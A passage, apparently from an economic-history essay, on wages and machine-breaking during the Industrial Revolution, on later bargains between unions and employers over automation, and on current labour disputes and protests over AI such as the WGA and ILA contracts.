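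The method assumes that a man who worked by the day could earn about as much in a year as a man with a yearly contract. Humphries and Weisdorf checked how the results would change if day labourers earned somewhat more, but not if they earned less. The threshers who had no work in winter did not find 300 days' work a year. By 1871 only about 16 per cent of hired farm workers had yearly contracts, so the series may describe the more secure part of the workforce.

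### North and south

A national average also combines places where wages moved in opposite directions. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared farm labourers' wages in 41 English counties in the 1760s and the 1830s. Money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrialising counties but by only 15 to 25 per cent in the agricultural ones. Prices rose by about 50 per cent, so real wages rose by 20 to 27 per cent in the industrialising counties and fell by 17 to 23 per cent in the agricultural ones. In the 1760s the northern counties had been among the worst paid in England.

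Kelly and colleagues call the stagnation of living standards largely "a statistical artefact". The average did not rise even on their own figures, but they add that a labourer's prospects depended on his county. Many people evidently knew this, since Lancashire's population more than quadrupled between 1761 and 1831, while that of the depressed counties grew by a quarter to a third. However, farm wages do not show what happened to the people whose work the machines took. A Lancashire farmhand could do well in the same decades that nearby weavers became poor.

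Those who moved to the towns for better pay also risked their health, which wage series do not measure. Slides in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* put life expectancy at birth in 1811–20 at 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside. Fifty years later it had risen slightly in the towns and by three years in the countryside, but the average for England and Wales had barely changed, at about 41, because so many more people lived in towns.

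### How one wage can both stagnate and grow

Crafts's main objection concerns who received the gains. The consumption wage is the money wage divided by the prices of what workers buy, and it measures a household's living standard. The product wage is the money wage divided by the prices of everything the country produces, and it measures what labour costs employers relative to what they sell. The product wage is the right one for calculating the labour share.

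Suppose a mill worker makes 12 yards of cloth a week, which sell at 20 pence a yard, and earns half of the 240 pence they bring in. Better machines then raise output to 20 yards, and competition cuts the price to 12 pence. The cloth still brings in 240 pence and the worker still earns 120. That wage now equals 10 yards of cloth instead of 6, so the product wage has risen by two-thirds, the same as output. But if bread and rent cost what they did before, and the worker buys little cloth, the consumption wage has hardly changed. The mill owner has no more money than before either. The gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

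Something like this happened to Britain. Its exports became so much cheaper that by 1840 a given quantity of them bought 44 per cent fewer imports than in 1801. Crafts calculated both kinds of wage from newer estimates of national output and its prices, which Allen did not have in 2009.

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
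| 1810 | 119 | 110 | 110 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

*Crafts's estimates for Britain, with 1770 as 100.*

By 1830 workers could buy only 14 per cent more than in 1770, although output per worker had risen by 25 per cent. But the product wage, which is pay measured against the price of what workers produce, had risen by 24 per cent, so workers as a group still received about the same share of national income. Crafts kept this conclusion in a 2022 article and advised economists to look elsewhere for an example of machines sharply reducing the labour share.

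| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

*Crafts took his starting figure for 1800 from Allen's data.*

In Crafts's account profits still grew, from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. This is a problem for Allen's mechanism. With Crafts's shares for 1860, Allen's saving formula gives about £7.30 of saving per £100 of income, slightly less than in 1800. Yet the share of income that Britain invested rose from about 6 per cent in 1760 to 10 per cent in the 1850s. Either capitalists began to save more of each pound, or something other than their growing share paid for the investment.

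Crafts has the better argument about shares, because the product wage is the right measure for comparing what workers and employers received. His figures weaken the charge that employers as a class kept what the machines produced. But workers could still complain that they had little to show for fifty years of progress, because the consumption wage is what matters for a family's budget. Machine-breakers were also not disputing labour's share of the whole economy, and employers in one trade could gain at their workers' expense even if the average share held steady.

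Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, attributes slow wage growth to slow productivity growth. Famous inventions had changed only a few industries, and steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Population was also growing by more than 1 per cent a year. Crafts calculates that, under the conditions of earlier centuries, population growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead they had risen by nearly 12 per cent since 1770, so he concludes that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome. The comparison is fair for judging an economy, but it gave workers in 1812 no reason to be grateful for slow wage growth.

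### Why wages caught up

Consumption wages grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 1.01 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860. By a rough calculation from Crafts's figures, a little under half of this improvement came from faster growth in the product wage, which rose by 0.59 per cent a year in the first period and 0.99 per cent in the second. The rest came from prices, because the things workers bought had been getting more expensive relative to the things Britain made, and this stopped after 1830.

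Faster productivity growth is the simplest explanation for the first part. Output per worker grew three times as fast after 1830 as in the previous thirty years, while steam power and railways were spreading. The capital accumulation in Allen's account may also have helped, since machines and railways had to be financed from savings. Prices are harder to explain. The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 probably helped keep food cheap, but export prices also stopped falling so steeply relative to import prices, and the figures do not separate the two effects. They do suggest that Allen was too quick to treat food prices as incidental.

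New tasks came earlier than the spread of railway jobs suggests. Crafts cites an estimate that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Workers' families stayed at about 61 per cent, so this growth did not come from a shrinking working class. It would have helped clerks and shopkeepers more than former croppers, and it was well under way while wages were still flat.

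Unions and the vote came too late to have ended the pause in wage growth. Consumption wages rose by 17 per cent in the 1840s, but most unskilled workers had no union until the 1880s, and few working men could vote before the reform of 1867. Both may have mattered afterwards. On Allen's figures, real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year between 1860 and 1900, while output per worker grew by only 1.03 per cent. Faster technical progress and more capital can explain why wages kept up with output more easily than why they grew faster. Cheap American grain and mass emigration could also have raised real wages in those years, so the whole difference can't be assigned to workers' bargaining power. Allen's model fits the period after 1860 less well than the period before, and he attributes this to Britain's growing openness to the world.

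Allen has since offered another reason for the pause. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), he argues that average pay stayed flat because wages rose in the expanding trades and fell in the hand trades. Handloom weavers were 10 per cent of the male workforce in 1820. If a tenth of workers start on average pay and lose half of it, the average falls by 5 per cent, and everyone else needs a rise of nearly 6 per cent to make up for it. One trade therefore cannot explain a pause of several decades, but other hand trades also suffered. Women who made lace by hand on pillows could make five meshes a minute, and by the 1850s a steam-powered machine made 40,000. Displaced weavers moved into framework knitting, which was easy to learn, and drove down pay there too. On this account, average pay could rise only once factories had completely replaced the hand trades.

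This explanation is gloomier than the one Allen gave in 2009, in which capital eventually raised the pay of workers in general. In the new explanation, part of the recovery comes from the disappearance of the worst-paid trades. Allen also abandoned the kind of growth model he had used before, saying it did not fit the facts of the Industrial Revolution or of the past fifty years.

### Four phases since 1620

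The 2021 study divides the last four centuries into two good periods for wages and two bad ones, first in Britain and then in the United States. Between 1620 and 1770 British merchants sold increasing amounts of cottage-made goods to Europe and the colonies, output per worker rose by half, and most wages rose too. From 1770 to 1867 factories replaced cottage production, and average wages stagnated until about 1840. From 1867 to 1973, with America in the lead, manufacturing grew and wages kept pace with output. Firms kept inventing goods, such as cars, that people had not known they wanted. Since 1973 services have replaced factories as the main source of new jobs, and the average income of American employees has hardly risen.

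Allen concludes that wages fall behind when a new economic system replaces an old one. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only two bad periods, and one of the good periods does not fit it well. Farming employed 53 per cent of American workers in 1869, and most of those jobs had gone by 1973. That change was as large as the loss of the cottage trades, but wages rose throughout.

For the latest period, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of automation more directly in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth. To estimate how much of each group's work machines had taken over, they used the industries it worked in and how routine its jobs were. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth, and automation accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes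 in relative wages between groups from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that it lowered real wages by 8.8 per cent for men who had not finished high school and by 2.3 per cent for women who had not. In their model, automation can cause such losses when machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace.

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute put much more weight on policy. Their 2021 study attributed more than half of the gap between productivity and the pay of the typical American worker to high unemployment, weaker unions and globalisation. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the effect of union decline and found that it was small. However, firms can automate more easily when unions are weak, so a statistical test may attribute to automation some effects that union decline made possible. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates also compare the average pay of groups,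 so they do not capture differences within each group, and much American inequality is between people of the same age and education.

Events since 2020 support the view that workers gain when labour is scarce. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), found that competition for workers after the pandemic raised the lowest wages fastest and undid a substantial part of the rise in inequality since 1980. This happened even though employers kept their machines. Handloom weavers had gained from scarce labour in much the same way before 1800.

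The dispute over prices extends to the United States. Martin Feldstein, in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), counted benefits such as health insurance as pay and adjusted for inflation using the prices of what firms sold. On that measure, average pay nearly kept up with productivity between 1970 and 2006. As with Crafts's figures for Britain, living standards could still have been disappointing, and an average doesn't show how the men who had not finished high school fared.

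### The wait of a worker of 1811

Suppose a 10 per cent gain in real earnings is enough for a family to notice. The date by which the average worker had gained that much since 1811 depends on the wage series.

| Wage series | 10 per cent better off by | Years after 1811 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | 1826 | 15 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 1830 | 19 |
| Crafts, consumption wage | 1835 | 24 |
| Allen, 2009 growth rates | 1841 | 30 |

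*The first two rows assume steady growth at each series' average rate for 1780 to 1840. The third assumes steady growth within each decade. The last assumes no growth until 1830 and 0.86 per cent a year after that.*

A man who was 25 in 1811 would have waited for the gain until he was 40 on the most favourable estimate and 55 on the least favourable. On Feinstein's broader measure of family living standards, he might have reached his sixties without a gain of that size. The wait also depended on where he lived. A farm labourer in Lancashire could have been better off well before 1835, while one in a southern agricultural county was probably still worse off in the 1830s than his grandfather had been in the 1760s.

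These dates apply to a worker who earned the average wage throughout. A cotton weaver who stayed at his handloom never again earned as much as he had in 1806. If his family gained at all by the 1840s, it was probably through a son or daughter who had found other work.

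## What resistance achieved

Hardly anyone who fought a machine kept it out for good. Some workers delayed it, some won compensation for accepting it, and some got nothing. A decade's delay was valuable to a craftsman of fifty in 1811. On most estimates, the average worker then waited between 15 and 30 years to be noticeably better off, and the craftsman's working life would be over before the gains arrived.

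### Fourteen years in Trowbridge

The shearmen of Wiltshire, the counterparts of Yorkshire's croppers, earned about 12 shillings a week in 1803. This was more than most weavers earned, largely because the shearmen controlled entry to their craft. According to British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550*, clothiers in neighbouring Gloucestershire began using the gig mill on fine cloth in the 1790s, got a better finish and took trade from Wiltshire. When a slump followed the short peace with France, some Wiltshire clothiers set up gig mills too.

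The shearmen wanted the machines removed, the old statutes enforced and their pay left alone. In the summer of 1802 the Trowbridge shearmen went on strike, and on the night of 22 July somebody burned down nearby Littleton Mill, at a cost of £8,000. The mill owners then dropped their threatened pay cuts, according to the Tolpuddle Martyrs website, which covers labour history. The government sent a London magistrate, who found a shearman willing to talk about the union. Thomas Helliker, an apprentice, was convicted on contradictory evidence and hanged on his nineteenth birthday.

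The shearmen lost their legal fight completely when Parliament repealed the statutes in 1809, but they did better in practice. The shearing frame was slow to reach Trowbridge and spread quickly only after 1816. A petition from that year, quoted by Hobsbawm, complained that the town had no gig mills or frames during the war but that their number was now "Increasing Every Day". Clothiers had reason to be careful. In 1808 someone shot at John Jones, the owner of Littleton Mill, and the Clark brothers of Trowbridge stopped finishing their own cloth that year, possibly because of the renewed violence.

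A farm labourer earned about 8 shillings a week in the 1790s. If that was the shearman's alternative, the fourteen-year delay was worth 4 shillings a week to him, or roughly £145 in total. This estimate is rough, because not every shearman would have lost his place in 1802 and wages moved during the war. Resistance was also not the only cause of the delay. Many small manufacturers disliked machines that favoured their larger rivals, magistrates were slow to help, and Hobsbawm admits that nobody can separate the workers' part in such delays from the employers' reluctance.

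The delay did not ruin the trade, at least while the war lasted. The French Revolution had removed a major competitor, and one clothier said in 1803 that "we have had the market of the world in our hands". The Clarks' capital grew from £1,634 in 1804 to £10,929 in 1815. The industry shrank after the peace, but British History Online attributes much of the decline to foreign tariffs, a tax on imported wool and lost export markets. This weakens Mokyr's example of the West of England as a district that resistance ruined, but does not refute him, since a late start with machinery cannot have helped once competitors returned.

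The county's hand spinners had no such success. Spinning machines arrived without disturbance up to 1791, probably because the women who lost the work lived scattered across the countryside. Landlords and parish officers protested instead, since they had to pay for poor relief. In 1793 they offered clothiers a subsidy to keep sending spinning out to the villages, but this did not save the work.

### Norwich and Lancashire

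The evidence from Norwich is weaker. Hobsbawm says only that fear of the city's weavers "is supposed to have" kept machines out. Norwich's famous worsted trade then moved to the West Riding of Yorkshire, which also had cheap coal and spinning mills nearby. If the weavers did keep machines out, doing so did not save their trade.

By 1826 Lancashire's weavers had already gone on strike, in 1808 and 1818, petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and appealed directly to mill owners. East Lancashire had about 60,000 weavers, two-fifths of its population, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*. That year they earned between 5 and 8 shillings a week when they had work, and a financial crisis had left at least half of them with little or none. Ministers refused to intervene, arguing that state relief would encourage employers to pay even less.

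On 24 April 1826 thousands of people met at Whinney Hill, near Accrington, and over four days they broke more than 1,100 power looms. The Weavers Uprising Bicentennial Committee's *1826 Weavers Uprising* (2026) stresses that they meant to spare other property and hurt nobody. At Chatterton on the third day, soldiers fired 600 bullets into the crowd over fifteen minutes and killed at least six people. The survivors regrouped and broke more looms. Courts sentenced 41 people to death, but the authorities later commuted every sentence.

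The weavers did not get their minimum wage. Some manufacturers tried to introduce one, but the government would not enforce it. The weavers may have won some food, however. *The Lancashire "Rising" of 1826* (1994) begins with a letter from William Huskisson, the minister for trade. In early April 1826 he asked for an immediate loosening of the Corn Laws and was ignored. At the start of May, with Lancashire still unsettled, the government asked Parliament to release foreign corn from bonded warehouses.

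The rising failed as an attack on machinery. The historian John Stevenson calls it "ineffective" because manufacturers soon brought in new looms. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820 and about 100,000 by 1833, an average increase of about 6,600 a year, so the weavers destroyed roughly as many looms as Britain added in two months. Hungry weavers who wanted ministers to notice them may have judged the rising by other measures.

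### Why French crowds did better

Crowds in France broke machines on a similar scale in 1789 and, by one account, delayed mechanisation by more than ten years. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, attributes the difference between the two countries to how far each state protected manufacturers. British manufacturers could expect soldiers to defend their machines and courts to punish rioters, whereas in revolutionary France the officials who should have protected manufacturers were often in danger themselves.

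The largest outbreak was around Rouen, in Normandy. On 14 July 1789, the day the Bastille fell in Paris, woollen workers crossed the Seine into the manufacturing suburb of Saint-Sever and smashed English-style spinning and carding machines. By the end of October, crowds in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. They were protesting about bread as much as machinery. Of 182 people arrested, fewer than three in ten worked in textiles, and farm labourers were the largest group.

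In Troyes, in Champagne, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, on 9 September after posters accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned machine spinning, although this would put at least 800 people out of work. Leading firms quietly dropped their plans to buy Arkwright's machines. Two years later hundreds of women spinners stopped an attempt to introduce jennies. Manufacturers turned to linen and to weaving fine cotton by hand with thread from elsewhere. Serious investment in machinery did not resume until Napoleon's Consulate, which began in 1799.

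The inventor Jacques Sauvade spent six years and 5,000 livres on a workshop in Saint-Étienne that stamped forks and buckles out of sheet metal. On 1 September 1789, fork-makers gathered outside. Sauvade promised to delay the work until people believed it would create jobs, and he handed the mayor two cylinders the rolling mill needed to run. The crowd came back anyway and burned the workshop. Sauvade received 1,500 livres in compensation and moved his fork-making to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where metalworkers accepted the machines. Fork-making flourished there into the nineteenth century but died out in Saint-Étienne.

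Horn contrasts Sauvade with Hargreaves, who left Lancashire after crowds wrecked his spinning jennies and moved to Nottinghamshire, a county also known for machine-breaking. Horn thinks only a man who trusted the state would have moved there. But both inventors left the place where they were attacked and carried on elsewhere, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the two governments than Horn suggests. His better evidence is the 155 barracks that Britain built in its industrial districts between 1792 and 1815, and the change in British policy over time. After West Country weavers wrecked looms in 1726 and 1727, ministers urged both sides to settle, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. Luddites who did much the same in 1812 faced 12,000 soldiers, and their price agreements had no legal force.

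Other historians, including Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, concluded that workers' hostility was no serious obstacle to machinery in France. Horn disputes this, citing what manufacturers wrote at the time. Manufacturers in Troyes blamed riots for their failure to invest, but in a petition asking the National Assembly for money, which gave them a motive to blame somebody else. Horn also says that poor transport, shortages of raw materials and skilled labour, smuggling and war held French industry back after 1799. Machine-breaking probably explains the lost decade in Troyes, but it cannot by itself explain why France was a generation behind Britain in 1815.

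Horn's shorter essay, *Machine-Breaking in England and France* (Saylor Academy), concludes that French crowds "largely got what they wanted", while English machine-breakers hastened the trend they were resisting. That is too harsh on the English, because Horn also lists English successes, including a 1787 riot in Leicester that discouraged machine spinning for a generation and the absence of threshing machines from much of southern England after 1830.

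Threats also worked even when no one carried them out. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a Lords committee that he thought owners on the Tyne and Wear could not cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines and their machinery. Hobsbawm argues that such fears kept wages steady, and that for weavers, seamen and miners before national unions, riot was at least as effective as any other method. Steady wages leave little trace in the records, so historians who count only broken machines and hangings probably underrate what the threat achieved.

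### Printers and the Linotype

A chapter on the Luddites in *Resistance to New Technology* criticises the habit of treating machine-breaking and orderly collective bargaining as entirely separate. Unions did, however, gain an option that few rioters had. Hobsbawm describes how they moved from keeping machines out to "capturing" them, so that union members would run them at union rates, a shift that became general from the mid-1890s.

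The Linotype, first used by a newspaper in 1886, cast a whole line of metal type from a keyboard and did the work of several men who set type by hand. The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, insisted that only trained printers operate the machine, at the full union rate, rather than trying to ban it. It largely succeeded. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), the economist George Barnett explained that employers agreed because a good hand compositor already knew spacing, punctuation and page layout, and so soon became a better operator than a typist new to the trade. Cheaper typesetting also led to bigger newspapers, and the trade kept growing.

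The arrangement lasted about seventy years, until computers could set type from anyone's keystrokes. In December 1962 New York's newspaper printers struck for better pay and for protection against automatic typesetting. They stayed out for 114 days and won a shorter week, a modest pay rise and tight limits on the new equipment. Readers and advertisers changed their habits. New York had seven large daily papers before the strike and three by 1967, although television and the growth of the suburbs would have closed some of them anyway.

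By 1974 the printers' leader, Bertram Powers, had decided to bargain away the control over automation that he could no longer keep. A contract running to 1984 let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate their composing rooms as they pleased, and it guaranteed about 1,800 printers work for life, with incentives to retire early. The *Times* last set pages in hot metal type in July 1978. Printers kept their wages while their craft disappeared, and in 1986 their union merged into the communications workers' union.

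### The bargain on the West Coast docks

The dockers' agreement of 1960 is the clearest case of workers accepting machines in exchange for payment. Before it, work rules on the Pacific coast of the United States limited the weight of a sling load, required men to unload and reload cargo that could have stayed on its pallet, and put more men in a gang than the job needed. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, concluded that the union would lose these rules one by one unless it traded them.

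The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement let the shipping companies change methods and install machines. The companies paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for the dockers. Fully registered dockers could not lose their jobs to the new methods, and the fund guaranteed them minimum weekly earnings if work ran short. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920, more than a year's basic pay, on top of his pension. He could instead leave at 62 and take the money as $220 a month for three years.

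Paul Hartman, an economist who measured output on the docks, found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that the companies saved several times what they had paid. Trade grew, helped by the war in Vietnam, so the deal was less risky for the men than they had feared and the earnings guarantee was hardly needed. The two sides renewed the deal in 1966. By then, shipping containers had begun to shift the packing of cargo to warehouses far from the waterfront, and in 1971 and 1972 the dockers struck for 134 days before winning a new guarantee of weekly pay. The number of dockers fell steeply over the following decades, but those who remained became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country.

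Unlike most workers who accept a new machine, the dockers could still bargain once it was in use. Their union covered every major port on the coast, employers still needed dockers to handle the cranes and containers, and shipowners lost money every day a ship waited. The dockers could therefore enforce the promise themselves each time a contract expired.

The agreement did much less for men without full registration, who worked alongside members but had no vote in the union. Many of them did the heaviest work without first claim on any of the guarantees.

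### Wapping

London's printers asked for something close to the New York terms and lost completely. Compositors on the national newspapers had kept the Linotype and sole control of the keyboards for years after cheaper methods were available. *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* shut down for eleven months in 1978 and 1979 in a dispute over new technology, and when they reopened the printers still did the typing, which they kept for about six years.

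New laws then restricted picketing and made unions liable for damages. In 1983 the compositors' union, the National Graphical Association, tried to stop Eddy Shah, a Warrington newspaper owner, from producing his local papers without its members. Courts fined the union heavily, and it gave up. Meanwhile, Rupert Murdoch's News International, which published four national papers, equipped a plant at Wapping in east London where journalists could type their own copy into a computer. The company wanted to end strikes and union control over hiring, while the unions wanted jobs for life.

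The print unions at News International struck on 24 January 1986. The company dismissed about 5,500 people, printed its papers at Wapping that weekend with the help of members of the electricians' union, and sent them out by lorry so that railway workers could not stop them. Pickets stayed at the gates for 54 weeks. In February 1987 the unions accepted redundancy money and ended the strike. Within a few years every national newspaper had adopted the new production methods, and most had left Fleet Street. Lower costs also helped newcomers such as *The Independent*, which began publishing in October 1986.

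The London printers made as good a case as the New York printers, but they made it too late. In New York, Powers signed while his members could still stop the presses and the publishers had no other plant. In London, Murdoch had a finished plant and people to run it by January 1986. Something similar happened at the *Washington Post* in 1975. Pressmen damaged the presses as they walked out, more than 500 journalists refused to support them, and in December the paper hired permanent replacements.

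### Quiet resistance in Sialkot

Workers can also hold back new technology without striking or breaking anything. In Sialkot, Pakistan, which makes a large share of the world's hand-stitched footballs, cutters use metal dies to stamp hexagonal and pentagonal panels out of sheets of artificial leather. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues designed a die that fitted the pentagons together more closely, so that a sheet yielded about 270 instead of 250. They gave it free to 35 randomly chosen firms. Nearly all stood to gain, yet after 15 months only a handful were using it.

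Most cutters earned a fixed sum per piece, so they gained nothing from saving leather, and the new die slowed them down at first. A cutter who takes a tenth longer over each ball earns about 9 per cent less a day. Owners mostly relied on their cutters to judge the die, and the cutters said it was no good. One of the few firms to adopt the die on a large scale guaranteed its workers a monthly salary.

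In a second trial, the researchers randomly selected some of the firms that had the die and offered one cutter and one printer in each about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use it. Significantly more of these firms adopted the die than of those without the offer, so a payment that was trivial for the firm reduced resistance that had cost it far more. The sample was only about 30 firms. The payment also both made up for the workers' lost earnings and led them to give a demonstration that the owner could judge for himself, so either effect could explain the result.

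Economists usually expect this kind of bargain to fail, but it was easy here because the harm was small and temporary, and each worker could get the money at once without having to trust anyone. A month's pay would not have been enough for a cropper, who stood to lose his trade.

### When the work can go elsewhere

Resistance in one place achieves little if customers can buy cheaply from another. In the earlier cloth example, a hundred hand workers earn 2,000 shillings a week making cloth that a machine makes for 800. Suppose their town bans the machine and a rival town does not. If carting the rival's cloth costs 1,500 shillings, it costs 2,300 delivered, and the ban protects the hand workers. If a canal cuts the transport cost to 300, the cloth costs 1,100 delivered, and the hand workers can keep their customers only by accepting 11 shillings a week each. That is barely more than the 10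 they could earn elsewhere, so the ban is almost worthless to them.

Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente (2020) base a theory of industrialisation on this reasoning in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*. They argue that skilled workers' organisations stop fighting machines once neighbouring towns compete closely enough to make resistance pointless. A large market is not enough if each town's guild is protected from competition with other towns. They use this to explain why England industrialised long before China. A version of their model fitted to the distances between towns gives roughly the right dates for both. Holmes and Schmitz had made a related point about trade between countries. The theory is persuasive about incentives, but England and China differed in so many other ways that matching two dates is a weak test of it.

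Wiltshire partly fits the theory. Competition from Gloucestershire pushed the clothiers towards gig mills, yet the shearmen resisted. They were able to because the war had removed so many foreign rivals that both slow and fast producers had work. Foreign competition returned with the peace of 1815, and within a year or so shearing frames were spreading through Trowbridge.

Employers also moved to escape resistance. A Bradford-on-Avon clothier named Hill opened a factory at Malmesbury in 1790, well outside Wiltshire's cloth district, so that nobody would interfere with his machines. Schofield (1998) notes in *Social Unrest* that the Blackburn district had driven out Hargreaves and then the Peels, a family of cotton manufacturers, long before the rising of 1826.

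The silk weavers of Spitalfields had protected wages for half a century, longer than any other group discussed here except the Linotype printers. Their riots won them a ban on French silk and, in 1773, a legal minimum wage. Many masters supported the wage law because it kept the district peaceful. But it covered only London and its surroundings, so other masters sent work to Essex and beyond, where weavers cost less. Parliament repealed the law in 1824 and let French silk in two years later, and the trade in Spitalfields collapsed.

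From 1968 the British dockers' union kept container ships out of new terminals at Tilbury, on the Thames, for about two years while it bargained over jobs. The traffic went to Felixstowe, a small port in Suffolk outside the national scheme that protected dockers' employment, and Felixstowe became the country's largest container port. On the Pacific coast, a ship that avoided one port would have met the same union at the next.

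### What made a gain last

Force seldom did more than delay the machines. The delay was longest where the authorities were unwilling or afraid to defend them, as in Troyes, or where many employers were partly sympathetic to the workers, as in Wiltshire. Delay could be enough for a man near the end of his working life, but it did not help his apprentice.

Workers won lasting gains through agreements, but they needed to be able to stop production when they signed, with no finished plant or rival port ready to take over, and to enforce the agreement afterwards. Most machine-breakers could do neither. To enforce their agreements, the dockers could strike again, the New York printers had a contract that courts would uphold, and the Spitalfields weavers had a statute. The Nottingham knitters had only the promises of hosiers who were competing with one another.

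Workers also did better when the machine saved employers a lot of money. Shipping companies could pay $29 million because they were gaining far more. A machine only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces leaves little money to share, however well the workers are organised.

Customers did better under these bargains than under a successful ban, because employers installed the machines and workers received only part of the savings. The people who lost most were often those not yet in the trade. Publishers could afford the guarantee to 1,800 New York printers because they would never have to hire another one. An eighteen-year-old who hoped to become a compositor in 1975 had no say in the negotiations and got no compensation.

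## Who opposes AI now, what they want and what they have won

The printers and dockers who bargained over machines in the twentieth century wanted to protect their work and pay. People who opposed AI in 2025 and 2026 had differing aims, and some had no job at stake. The label "anti-AI" covers all of them, but meeting one group's demand may do nothing for another.

### Five demands

Many workers want their jobs and pay protected. In October 2026 the seven unionised staff of Solid State Books, a Washington bookshop, approved a contract that lets AI enhance their work but not replace them, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. Writers and artists also want consent and payment when companies use their work to train AI to produce similar material. Nurses and teachers often ask for control over how their employers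 use AI, such as the right to overrule it.

Other opponents fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. On 21 March 2026 protesters gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to demand a pause in AI development. Bowman's *Get with the times* (2026), an NPR story on the word "Luddite", used a photograph of them, although a pause would apply to the whole technology and not to its use in any one trade.

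People who live near data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Such counts probably include projects that would have run late anyway.

These demands can conflict. Building-trades unions have generally supported data centres because their members wire and plumb them. A novelist who is paid for training data has less reason to want training to stop.

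### Hollywood's writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, struck from 2 May to 27 September 2023. By the time the strike began, the studios had answered the union's AI proposals by offering annual meetings to discuss technology. The contract that ended the dispute went much further, and 99 per cent of voting members approved it, Michigan Public (2023) reported.

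Screenwriters' pay and credit depend on whether they write a first script or a rewrite. Without a rule, a studio could have had AI produce a poor script and then hired a writer to fix it for the lower rewriting fee. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the guild's eastern branch, explains that the contract prevents this by not counting AI-written material as a script or source material. A writer who revises it therefore gets the pay and credit of a first writer. Studios must tell writers when material comes from AI, and they cannot require anyone to use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees, though one who explained this option in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said, "Every writer I know loathes it."

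The rule resembles the one printers won for the Linotype. A studio can still generate scripts, but it saves little if it then needs a writer.

The 2023 contract did not settle whether scripts could be used to train AI. The guild only reserved the right to argue that this was already illegal or a breach of contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven film and streaming companies, urging them to act against AI firms that it accused of stealing writers' work.

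The 2026 contract renewal added little on AI. According to WGA's summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the company does not have to pay. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026), and it runs until May 2030.

By then the industry had shrunk and the writers' health fund was in trouble, so the guild concentrated on winning at least $321 million in extra contributions to the fund. Minimum pay will rise by about 11 per cent over four years. On AI training, the writers have the right to ask for money, and the courts may matter more to them than the contract does. In November 2025 the guild's two branches supported Thomson Reuters in its copyright case against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool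 on Reuters's material. Reuters won in a US appeals court in September 2026. But the judges distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, published in *The Rio Times* that November.

### The dockers' cranes

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockers from Maine to the Gulf of Mexico and is separate from the Pacific union that made the 1960 agreement. It had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology*. The dispute was about cranes rather than chatbots, but it shows what a union can win when it can stop an employer's business.

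About 20,000 dockers struck for three days in October 2024 and won a provisional pay rise of 62 per cent over six years, or about 8 per cent a year, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Talks on machinery broke down in November. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and issued a statement against port automation. The two sides agreed terms in January 2025, days before a second strike was due, and members ratified the contract the following month.

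Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that under the deal, employers cannot install equipment "devoid of human interaction". They need the union's agreement for other new technology, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides disagree. Employers must also add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use.

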